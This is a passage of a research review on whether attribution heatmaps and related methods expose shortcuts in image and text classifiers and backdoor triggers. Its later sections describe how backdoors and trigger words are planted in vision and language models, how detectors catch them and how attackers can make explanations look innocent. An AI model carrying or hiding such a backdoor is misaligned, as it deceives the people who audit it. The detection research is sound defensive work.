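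On X-rays from a Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner, the pneumothorax probes became confident early, as they might if the model were using scanner noise. But images from one scanner also had an "R" marker in the corner, which is a localised cue, and only four of that scanner's test images showed a pneumothorax. The researchers couldn't tell which kind of cue was responsible.

Probes can also find information that a model doesn't use. In the OSCAR study, a probe recovered patients' sex from the features of a biased X-ray network with an AUROC of 0.924. The AUROC was almost as high for the balanced network, at 0.909, although that network was much more accurate for the worst-served group.

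*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) has a similar problem. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, and each of its attention heads controls how much weight different patches get. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found that one of 144 heads concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over that corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected X-rays and hardly changed in the others.

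However, switching off the head in a diagnostic model changed predictions for affected X-rays about as often as for the rest (4.9% versus 5.2%). Switching off three suspicious heads changed 9.8% of predictions for affected X-rays and 11.7% for the rest.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other parts of the network carry the same information as the attention head, so testing the output can't reveal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text in the image. They first found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, where it may just respond to strong contrast. They could have checked whether painting over the text changed the diagnosis, but they reported only how it changed the attention.

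Sparse autoencoders come closer to naming an unexpected cue. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activations z as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z ≈ Σₖ aₖdₖ

Each dₖ is a direction in the network's features, and aₖ is its strength. Most of the aₖ are zero. The method is useful if each direction responds to one recognisable thing, such as a tube.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained one with 12,288 entries, 64 of them active at a time, on a chest X-ray network. They selected the 120 entries that best separated X-rays with and without a pneumothorax. A language model then described what each entry highlighted and scored how likely it was to be a spurious cue. Its descriptions included chest drains, heart monitor leads, printed text and a black border.

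One test of these descriptions used a classifier whose training data had a drain in every pneumothorax case and in no others. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Penalising the classifier for relying on the features the language model flagged raised its worst-group accuracy to the balanced classifier's level or above in several versions of the experiment. This is better evidence than a plausible description, because it shows that the flagged features affected the classifier's mistakes.

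But the test was small, with only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The signal was also partly known in advance. Even the general version of the prompt told the language model to look for medical equipment, and the team built the penalty from X-rays it had balanced using drain labels. A developer who had never thought of drains would not have those labels.

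The published examples are also all objects or marks in a particular part of the image. A feature that responds to tint or sharpness might be active over most of the image, and the language model would have to identify what the highlighted images had in common. A direct test would be to plant a tint in the training data and check whether the language model describes it.

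## Text classifiers: dataset artifacts and planted words

A cue in a text usually has both a place and a name. If a classifier of film reviews relies on an actor's name, an attribution method can highlight that name, and the reader doesn't have to guess what the highlight means. This should make text an easier case than textures or tints. But the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine, and attribution methods give each word a single score. (Strictly, they score tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

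### Labels that one sentence gives away

Some of the best-known shortcuts in text come from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build the large NLI datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

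The workers' habits left patterns in the hypotheses, which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues call annotation artifacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). Contradictions often contained "no", "never" or "nothing". Entailments used general words, such as "animals" for dogs, and neutral hypotheses often added a reason or purpose. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 67.0% of SNLI's test labels right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it got about 53%, compared with 35%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

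To find the telling words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The score is zero if the word and label occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. None of SNLI's five highest-scoring words for contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues.

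Researchers found these artifacts by counting words and by training a model on the hypothesis alone, not by using attribution. A heatmap might not have helped. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the hypothesis labeled a contradiction says she is not taking money for them. "Not" is an artifact here, but it also makes the sentence a contradiction. Attribution could therefore give "not" a high score whether the model compares the two sentences or ignores the premise. Very low attribution across the premise would be a more useful clue, but a reader would have to notice that the attribution was missing.

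Word counts have the opposite weakness, because they describe the data and not any particular model. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly. The best of three full NLI models was 93.4% accurate on the examples this classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that the full models relied heavily on artifacts. That is likely, though some of the examples the classifier got wrong may be harder for other reasons.

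### Question words that models ignored

Attribution has exposed some faults in text models. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a model to predict what type of answer a question needs. Integrated gradients showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

In a larger study, *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues looked for important words that received little attribution. They applied integrated gradients, which two of them had helped develop, to existing question-answering systems. One system answered questions about pictures. When asked how symmetrical some white bricks were, it correctly answered "very", but it had relied on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". It gave the same answer when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical".

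The researchers then used words with high attribution to write phrases that add nothing to a question, such as "in not a lot of words". For comparison, they wrote similar phrases from words with low attribution, such as "answer this". They attached these phrases to questions for the picture system and for Neural Programmer, which answers questions about tables.

| | Picture questions | Table questions |
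|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| One phrase with high-attribution words | 31.7–35.5% | 10.0–23.5% |
| All such phrases combined | 19% | 3.3% |
| One comparison phrase | 49.8–55.7% | 29.5–32.3% |
| All comparison phrases combined | 46.9% | 27.1% |

In the combined rows, a question counts as wrong if any one of the phrases causes a wrong answer. The table system was tested on eight variants with high-attribution words but only four comparison variants, so its combined figures exaggerate the difference. The single-phrase results are fairer, and they still show that attribution identified words with an unusually strong effect.

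Attribution also helped predict how a third system, which answered questions about paragraphs, would respond to misleading sentences. These sentences failed to fool the system 63% of the time when they left out a noun or adjective with high attribution in the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

Some of the most revealing tests did not need attribution. The system that answered questions about pictures kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when it was given no question. Integrated gradients used the same picture with an empty question as its baseline, so its scores were uninformative when the system gave the same answer to the blank question. The researchers had to exclude those questions, which meant the method could not analyse the cases where the system ignored the question most completely.

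### Planting words in reviews

Attribution methods can disagree sharply about the same sentence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling score. To find out which methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues developed a planted-signal test for text, similar to the tests with tags on X-rays.

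They planted three types of shortcut, using special tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- Single token: one token marks label 0 and another marks label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

The researchers copied texts from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each label according to the rule. These copies made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not be a reliable cue.

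They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, models trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

The main measure was precision at k, the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, with k set to the number of shortcut tokens. For example, if the shortcut is an ordered pair of tokens and a method ranks one first and the other ninth, its precision on that text is 0.5.

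The researchers tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence. The table shows the results for SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews.

| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
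| Gradient (length) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

No method was best in every case. The plain gradient was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Gradient × input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Performance also depended on the dataset. On a collection of toxic comments, the gradient's precision for single-token shortcuts in the LSTM was only 0.37.

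Small choices within a method could matter as much as the choice of method. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score. If the gradient is (3, −3), its length is about 4.2 but its average is 0, because the two parts cancel out. For BERT on SST-2, using the average instead of the length reduced single-token precision from 0.99 to 0.41. The choice of baseline had a similar effect for integrated gradients. On longer film reviews, BERT's single-token precision was 0.99 with one baseline and 0.28 with another.

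A developer who doesn't know what kind of shortcut to expect can't tell which of these settings to use. Bastings and colleagues suggest choosing a method by first planting the kind of shortcut that seems likely, but that also requires some idea of what the shortcut is.

These scores measure detection but not false alarms. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) addresses false alarms by looking for biases in the attribution methods themselves. In its controlled setting, the model should not have linked any word or position to a label, so a consistent preference for certain words or positions probably comes from the attribution method.

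### Why pairs of words are harder

A heatmap doesn't show how words combine to affect a model's score. For example, let a and c indicate whether each of two words is present (1) or absent (0). One model's score is a × c, which is 1 only when both words are present. Another model's score is (a + c)/2, so each word adds 1/2 regardless of the other.

Both models give a score of 1 to a text that contains both words. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and SHAP if it treats a missing word as zero, attribute one half to each word for both models, so the heatmaps are identical. Deleting one word distinguishes the models, because the first model's score falls to 0 and the second model's score falls only to one half.

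A rule based on token order is even harder to work out from a heatmap. Suppose texts with A before B have label 0, and texts with B before A have label 1. A perfect heatmap would highlight A and B in both cases, so the reader would have to compare several texts to realise that the order mattered. Bastings and colleagues measured whether both tokens reached the top of the ranking, not whether a person could work out the rule.

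Real shortcuts can take this form. Some film reviews include a rating such as "3 out of 10", and classifiers learn to use it. The "3" alone is of little use for predicting the review's sentiment, and the same words scattered through the review would be of no use.

The accuracy check is also weaker for pairs. Every text in the special test set contained the complete shortcut, so a model that ignored the context token would also have scored 100%. Ordinary training texts that contained only one of the two tokens made this less likely, but some of the LSTM's low scores could still be due to the model relying mainly on one token.

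### Tracing predictions to training examples

Some cues are relationships between words rather than individual words. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. In HANS, a test set designed to expose this tendency, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so even an accurate heatmap might highlight every word.

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared heatmaps with a method that finds the training examples behind a prediction. An influence function estimates how the prediction would change if the model had been trained without a given example:

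Influence = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The gradients ∇L are the same as in Bacha and George's method for images, and H describes the curvature of the training error as the model's weights change.

The influence estimates passed a basic check. Removing the 10% of training examples with the highest influence and retraining lowered BERT's confidence in its NLI predictions by 11.6 points, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. The two kinds of explanation broadly agreed for sentiment, where training examples containing the most highlighted word tended to be influential, but not for NLI.

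For one HANS example, about a manager and a secretary, the most influential training pairs were on unrelated subjects, but in nearly all of them the hypothesis reused words from the premise. This suggested the word-overlap shortcut in a way that single-word scores could not. However, the pattern was equally strong whether or not BERT predicted entailment. Han and colleagues took this to mean that the model detects the overlap in both cases, but it could also mean that influence functions retrieve training pairs that resemble the test pair, whatever decided the prediction. The researchers warn that finding an artifact in influential examples does not prove that the model used it.

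In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues found influential training texts and then highlighted the words that made them influential. They tested this on 100 film reviews that contained a numerical rating. Reversing the rating changed BERT's prediction for 34% of the reviews, which confirmed that the model used it. A number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words for 64% of reviews with plain gradients, 78% with integrated gradients and 48% to 99% with combined methods. The researchers did not run the same test on a model that ignored ratings.

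They also reported artifacts they had not known about. In a classifier of offensive tweets, ordinary token attribution highlighted "you", "the" and punctuation marks. Masking "the" changed 12.7% of predictions, while masking a random token changed 1.8%. This is one of the clearer cases in which attribution revealed an unknown signal and an edit test supported the finding.

In another dataset, which contained yes/no questions, the team suspected from influential training examples that the model relied on how a question was phrased. They changed questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" to ask whether X was different from Y. This should have reversed every answer, but only 23% of the model's answers changed.

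Finally, the team asked nine graduate students who had worked with similar models to find planted artifacts in film reviews. The artifacts were adjectives, first names or pronouns that correlated with a label in the training set but not in the test set. Each student did three tasks, each with a different explanation method and type of artifact, and saw ten misclassified reviews per task. They could also enter their own text to see what the model predicted.

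| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Average number of texts tried | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

The combined method did best, but the students still missed more than half of the artifacts, even though the researchers had told them to look for words associated with one sentiment. With only nine people, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% is uncertain. No group worked without explanations, so we can't tell how many artifacts the students would have found just by trying their own texts. They tried the most texts with the combined method, which may explain part of its advantage.

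### Tests on generative language models

Most current language models generate text, unlike BERT, which fills in missing words. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) tested GPT-2, an early generative model, by planting actors' names in film reviews. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones.

The names had a large effect even though they were rare. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained the shortcut, inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. When 1% contained it, the model misclassified every review in which the name contradicted the sentiment. A developer would be unlikely to find such a rare cue by browsing the training reviews.

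To test attribution, the researchers put either the "negative" actor's name or a random name into the same positive reviews and compared the scores each name received, which also penalises false alarms. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. The researchers' own method, which traces the output of influential attention heads back to individual words, matched LIME on AUROC and left a wider gap between the scores. It also needed one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000.

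To use the test, someone must already know to compare names. The researchers also warn that their method could mislead when a model processes a sentence properly, because information about the whole sentence may collect at the final full stop, which would then receive a high score.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied cues that nobody had planted in newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. They tested whether words for race, gender or religion affected the models' hate-speech predictions. They replaced each such word with one for another group, measured how much the prediction changed, and checked whether the change was larger when the original word had a high attribution score.

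The best methods identified the affected predictions. For Qwen3-4B and race, the researchers flagged the half of 4,000 predictions with the highest gradient scores on those words. The average change was 5.02 in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. When GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model, judged which predictions were biased, the averages were 4.42 for those it flagged and 2.35 for the rest. As in the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, the length of the gradient worked much better than the average of its components.

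But attribution scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. A simple test that swapped the words in a small validation set worked better and often took less computation.

The study also left out models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues found that attribution for such models fell mainly on the reasoning steps and not on the input text, which limits how far these results apply to many current models. Computation is another obstacle. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) notes that SHAP's use with classifiers built on large language models remains underexplored, largely because SHAP requires many runs of the model.

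Agreement between methods is not a reliable check on these results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied attribution to GPT-2's internal features in a sentiment task. The methods agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but agreed poorly with the measured effects of changing those features. Their AUROC for identifying a sentiment signal was 0.792 when the signal had been inserted into a sentence, but 0.520, close to guessing, when it had been deleted.

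### Proposing patterns and testing them

Language models have made it easier to search for text shortcuts without attribution. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used one to read training examples and propose suspicious patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false for a text. They kept the patterns that were statistically linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrote texts to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label, and they measured how the classifier's prediction changed.

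On MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, including the familiar ones of negation and overlapping words. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them, but RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, used only six. In one pattern, the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". This pattern was strongly linked to contradiction, but neither model relied on it, so anyone using word statistics alone would have wrongly concluded that both did.

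This approach suits combinations of words, which are hard to read from a heatmap but can be described directly in code. It can't find shortcuts based on topic or writing style, because those are hard to express as a simple true-or-false rule. The edits can also change a text's label, which happened in six of 100 rewritten texts checked by hand. An edit that removes several patterns at once can overstate the effect of each.

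## Controlled experiments: finding backdoor triggers

A model with a backdoor, also called a trojan, is meant to work normally until a trigger appears in its input. One model in this research recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies a stop sign with a yellow flower stuck on it as a warning sign. As in other planted-signal tests, the researchers know exactly what causes the wrong answer. Backdoors are also a realistic challenge, because a model with one can pass every test on ordinary data.

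A heatmap can reveal a backdoor trigger only if the person checking the model has an input that contains it. If the model misclassifies a stop sign with a flower on it, a good heatmap should highlight the flower. With only ordinary stop signs to test, the heatmaps will look normal, like the one for the untagged horse.

### The same models with and without the trigger

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested both situations on the same six image classifiers. The backdoors lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most one percentage point, but the classifiers got almost every triggered picture wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained 12 normal classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. They then gave each heatmap an anomaly score:

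A(x) = average of d(z, zᵢ) / average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here z is the suspect model's map of picture x, z₁ to z₁₂ are the normal models' maps of the same picture, and d measures how different two maps look. A score near 1 means the suspect map differs from the normal maps about as much as they differ from each other. Adebayo and colleagues did not compare normal models with each other in this way in their hospital-tag experiments.

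For clean images, Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 of them and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than every normal model's. Under this rule, an additional normal model would be counted as detected by chance about one time in 13. For triggered images, they measured how well the score separated 40 images with the trigger from 40 without it.

| Method | Backdoored models detected from clean pictures | AUROC for picking out triggered pictures |
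|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 0.96–1.00 |

The contrast is large, but the last column probably overstates how well the attribution methods work. Each map explained the class that its model predicted, and the backdoored model usually predicted a different class from the normal models on triggered pictures. That alone could make the maps differ, even if none of them highlighted the trigger. Comparing only the models' predictions would have identified most of the same pictures.

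The clean-picture results are also unstable. Guided Backpropagation detected one of the six models when the researchers used a second network to measure the difference between maps, and five when they used a third. They designed the test to be easy, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Half of the backdoors came from altering 30–50% of the training data, and few developers have 12 normal copies of a suspect model.

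Clean pictures still contain some evidence of a backdoor. Caricatures, a method that draws what a network's layers respond to rather than scoring pixels, detected all six models.

### SentiNet: cutting out the highlighted region

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turned heatmaps into an automatic defence for models already in use. It checks each incoming picture in five steps:

1. Make a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep every area above 15% of the maximum.
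2. Find two other classes that the network sees in parts of the picture, map those too, and subtract their areas. In a photograph of a face with a trigger, this should remove the face and leave the trigger.
3. Paste the remaining region onto clean pictures and count how many the network now assigns to the suspect picture's class.
4. Repeat the pasting with random noise in place of the region's contents, and record the network's average confidence.
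5. Compare both numbers with those for clean pictures, and flag the suspect picture if they are unusual.

The fourth step is needed because a large region can change a prediction just by covering the object. If the region is a trigger, its contents should change the predictions for many pictures, while noise of the same shape should change few. A harmless region should either change few predictions or be so large that the noise changes many too.

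A small square trigger made a face-recognition network identify 368 of 400 faces as the same actor. SentiNet flagged 365 of those 368 pictures and one of 400 clean ones. It did worse on the stop signs, flagging 114 of the 134 signs on which the flower trigger had worked (85%) and 19 of 145 clean signs (13%). Chou and colleagues think the road-sign network's coarser heatmaps caused the worse results, because the cut-out region often included other parts of the sign.

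SentiNet uses attribution only to propose a region. It then decides whether to flag the region by pasting it onto other pictures, much like pasting the copyright tag onto a picture of a car. This makes SentiNet less vulnerable to false alarms than a heatmap alone, since a bright patch that has no effect on other pictures should not be flagged. But detection requires a trigger that is compact and works on many different pictures. Chou and colleagues found that detection became very difficult for large objects, which hide much of the picture whatever they contain.

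### How closely the maps match the trigger

SentiNet can work with a rough heatmap. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) measured how precisely seven attribution methods located triggers in 36 backdoored image classifiers. Half of the classifiers had a grey square trigger in one of three sizes, and the other half each had eight triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape.

The researchers drew a box around the brightest part of each map and compared it with a box around the trigger. Their overlap score is the area that the boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

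IOU = area(B ∩ B′) / area(B ∪ B′)

They also replaced everything inside the detected box with the original pixels and recorded how often this restored the correct prediction, a score they called the recovering rate. The table shows both scores for one network, VGG-16, where the trigger was a grey square in the bottom right corner of the image.

| Method | Overlap, 20-pixel square | Overlap, 60-pixel square | Recovery, 20-pixel square | Recovery, 60-pixel square |
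|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.27 | 73% | 24% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.66 | 0.28 | 88% | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.22 | 63% | 24% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 88% | 37% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.54 | 65% | 45% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 0.50 | 94% | 64% |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.43 | 98% | 60% |

(Occlusion slides a blank square over the picture and measures how the prediction changes. Feature ablation does the same with a fixed grid of patches.)

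Every method in this table had worse recovery for the larger square. On VGG-16, plain gradients often highlighted only the edges of a large trigger, so replacing the highlighted area left enough of the trigger to fool the network. But on AlexNet, with the square in a random position, the plain gradient's overlap rose from 0.57 to 0.74 as the square grew. No method was best on all the networks.

Lin and colleagues concluded that only one of the seven methods, LIME, could highlight the whole trigger. LIME had the best recovering rate on 14 of the 18 classifiers with several triggers, often 100%. Yet its overlap on the same classifiers was sometimes below 0.2. A box much larger than the trigger would produce both results, because replacing the whole picture with the original always restores the original prediction. Maps that highlight too much can therefore get a high recovering rate.

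The overlap score can be too harsh. A box twice as wide and twice as tall as the trigger scores only 0.25 even if it contains the whole trigger, though a person might still spot the trigger easily. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) argues that the earlier design doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction. Its benchmark uses each map to choose which pixels of a triggered picture to swap for clean ones.

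### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

Neither benchmark shows whether a method does better than a map that ignores the model. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, included that comparison. They planted 12 backdoors in a classifier that recognises the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

- Four patch triggers, such as a smiley emoji or a strawberry, pasted at a random position. These worked on 92–98% of pictures.
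- Four style triggers, which repaint the whole picture to look like jellybeans or wood grain, for example. These worked on 82–100%.
- Four natural triggers, which are ordinary objects already in the picture. A picture with a fork in it, for example, should come out as "cicada". These worked on only 31–43%.

The researchers used 16 attribution methods to make maps of 100 pictures with patch triggers, on two networks. They calculated the correlation between each map and a mask of the patch. As a baseline, they did the same with an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the model.

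Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including LIME and plain gradients, beat it on average, but only modestly. The other ten, including integrated gradients and LRP, did not. The test conditions were favourable, because a developer looking for an unknown backdoor would not have 100 pictures containing its trigger.

Occlusion may have done well partly because the triggers were square patches, which are easy to find by hiding square areas. Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small features, large features and combinations of features. Correlation also penalises a map that highlights only part of the patch, even if a person could recognise the trigger from that part. Denain and Steinhardt read an earlier version of these results more generously, noting that most of the methods could approximately locate the trigger. The two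 readings are compatible, but an attribution map adds little if an edge detector locates the patch equally well.

### Checking a model before the trigger appears

In *NeuronInspect*, Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) tried to use heatmaps of clean pictures to find backdoors in a downloaded model before anyone uses it. For each picture, their method makes a heatmap for every class the model can predict. A clean stop sign therefore also gets heatmaps showing the evidence for "speed limit" and every other sign.

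This may let the method find a trigger that isn't in the picture. The gradient for the attacker's target class may be high where the trigger would go, just as the gradient for the tag in the horse example was high even on untagged photographs. Denain and Steinhardt mapped only the predicted class, which on a clean picture is rarely the attacker's target. That may help explain why their results on clean pictures were so much weaker.

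Nobody has to recognise the trigger in the maps. For each class, the software calculates three numbers from its maps:

- the total attribution, Σ|M|, which is low if the map highlights only a small area
- the roughness, Σ|∇²M|, which is low if the highlighted pixels form a smooth patch
- how much the highlighted area changes from one picture to another.

A trigger in a fixed place should make all three low. The software adds them up with chosen weights and looks for a class whose total f is unusually small:

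Anomaly index = |f − median| / MAD

MAD is the median distance of the classes' totals from their median. If five classes have totals of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 4, the median is 11 and the MAD is 1, so the last class has an index of 7. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Huang and colleagues trained 20 traffic-sign models with triggers that differed in size, pattern and the corner they occupied. NeuronInspect flagged only the target class in all 20, with indexes from 3.04 to 4.03. Neural Cleanse, an existing method that tries to reconstruct the trigger, did so in 11 and missed all four models with the largest trigger. NeuronInspect also detected a backdoor whose trigger was a faint pattern covering the whole image, but only narrowly, with an index of 2.24.

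These results show that clean pictures can reveal a backdoor, but they provide little evidence about false alarms. The comparison included only one clean traffic-sign model, with an index of 1.34, and one clean handwritten-digit model, whose index of 1.77 was not far below the cut-off. Without the other two measures, the change between pictures wrongly flagged two classes along with the correct one. The researchers also used different weights for the two datasets, and someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know which weights to choose. The triggers of different sizes were all in a fixed corner, which suits a method that looks for the same bright area in every map.

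### Generating the trigger

Casper and colleagues tried another way to search for triggers without triggered pictures. Feature synthesis tools generate images or patches that make the model predict a given class, and these may resemble the trigger. They tested nine such tools, including two of their own. For each of the 12 backdoors, people looked at the generated images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Of the 1,000 participants, 100 were assigned to each tool and another 100 saw the images from all nine.

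Even with the best tools, people identified the trigger less than half the time on average. No tool worked for the style triggers. Showing people all the tools' images together produced the best overall result, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution methods. Synthesis tools do need less, because they work without the trigger. It is harder to judge whether they do more, since the researchers scored attribution maps by their correlation with a mask and synthesis tools by people's answers. Those people chose from eight options, which is easier than real debugging, where nobody supplies a list that includes the right answer. The researchers add that networks tend to learn planted backdoors very strongly, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find.

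A later competition on the same benchmark set a new record, but Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, still found it challenging to help people diagnose backdoors reliably. One entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), came third, and its developers also used it to identify all four of the competition's secret backdoors. It tests how sensitive a network is to concepts described in words, so it doesn't need a picture of the trigger either. It is not an attribution method in the sense of scoring parts of an input.

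### Triggers that cover the whole picture

The style triggers expose a gap in these benchmarks. Casper and colleagues tested attribution only on patches, and their score is undefined for a trigger that changes every pixel, because it relies on correlation with a mask that would then be uniform. As with texture and tint, an accurate map of such an image would highlight no particular region.

Recent surveys describe the same limit. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) finds that explanation-based detection works best when a trigger leaves a spatial or statistical footprint. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), defences designed for compact patches can fail badly when the trigger is blended into the whole image or varies between images.

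Newer heatmap evidence still comes mainly from visible patches. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps of traffic signs and ImageNet pictures before and after software removes the trigger. The maps highlight the area around the trigger when one or more patches are present, and the sign or animal after removal. A useful map should do this, but these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

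For less visible triggers, some researchers now examine the network's internals. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in the network's features that represents the trigger, and confirmed by intervening on it that it controls the backdoor. They had to know the trigger to find this direction. They also found that networks process fixed patches differently from triggers spread over the picture. For spread-out triggers, they propose a check of the model's weights that needs no pictures.

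### Trigger words in language models

Attribution methods are good at identifying a trigger word when it is in the text. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), trigger words received much more attribution in backdoored models than in clean ones. Most of the image benchmarks lack this comparison with clean models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that integrated gradients singled out a trigger word, but no single word stood out when the trigger was a property of the whole text.

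*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports the highest success rate, but it uses attribution only after a separate detector has flagged an input. The detector monitors the internal activity of models that process both pictures and text, and attribution then shows which part of the input raised the detector's score. For Qwen3-VL, attribution ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases. The trigger was the ordinary word "image" or "images", which a reviewer might well have ignored in a heatmap without an alert. The detector was less accurate, catching 92.4% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagging 9.9% of clean ones in a test on another model.

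High attribution to a feature inside a language model is weaker evidence that the feature controls a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model answer in French, using sparse autoencoders to break the model's activity into features. Some features in the late layers had high attribution scores because they helped to produce the French words, but changing them did not control the backdoor. The researchers therefore treated attribution as supporting evidence and also tested the effect of removing or strengthening features.

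Developers can also check the explanations that language models write for their answers. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) ask a classifier for a label and a short reason, then measure how much of the reason's wording comes from the input. If a trigger has forced the label, the reason may have little to do with the text. The check needs 256 clean examples to set its threshold but no knowledge of the trigger. In tests on two models, five datasets and four standard kinds of attack, it separated triggered from clean inputs better than every other method tested. It was less reliable against attackers who had prepared for it, and a more elaborate version recovered only part of the lost reliability.

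Heatmaps have a similar weakness, because an attacker can train a model so that its explanations look innocent.

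## Field validation: can heatmaps warn of wrong predictions at a new hospital?

Developers of medical software often offer heatmaps as a check on individual predictions. If the model reports pneumonia on an X-ray and the heatmap beside the result highlights the wrong place, the doctor knows to distrust that prediction. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the hope in similar terms, and *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* recommends its maps for quickly assessing individual predictions.

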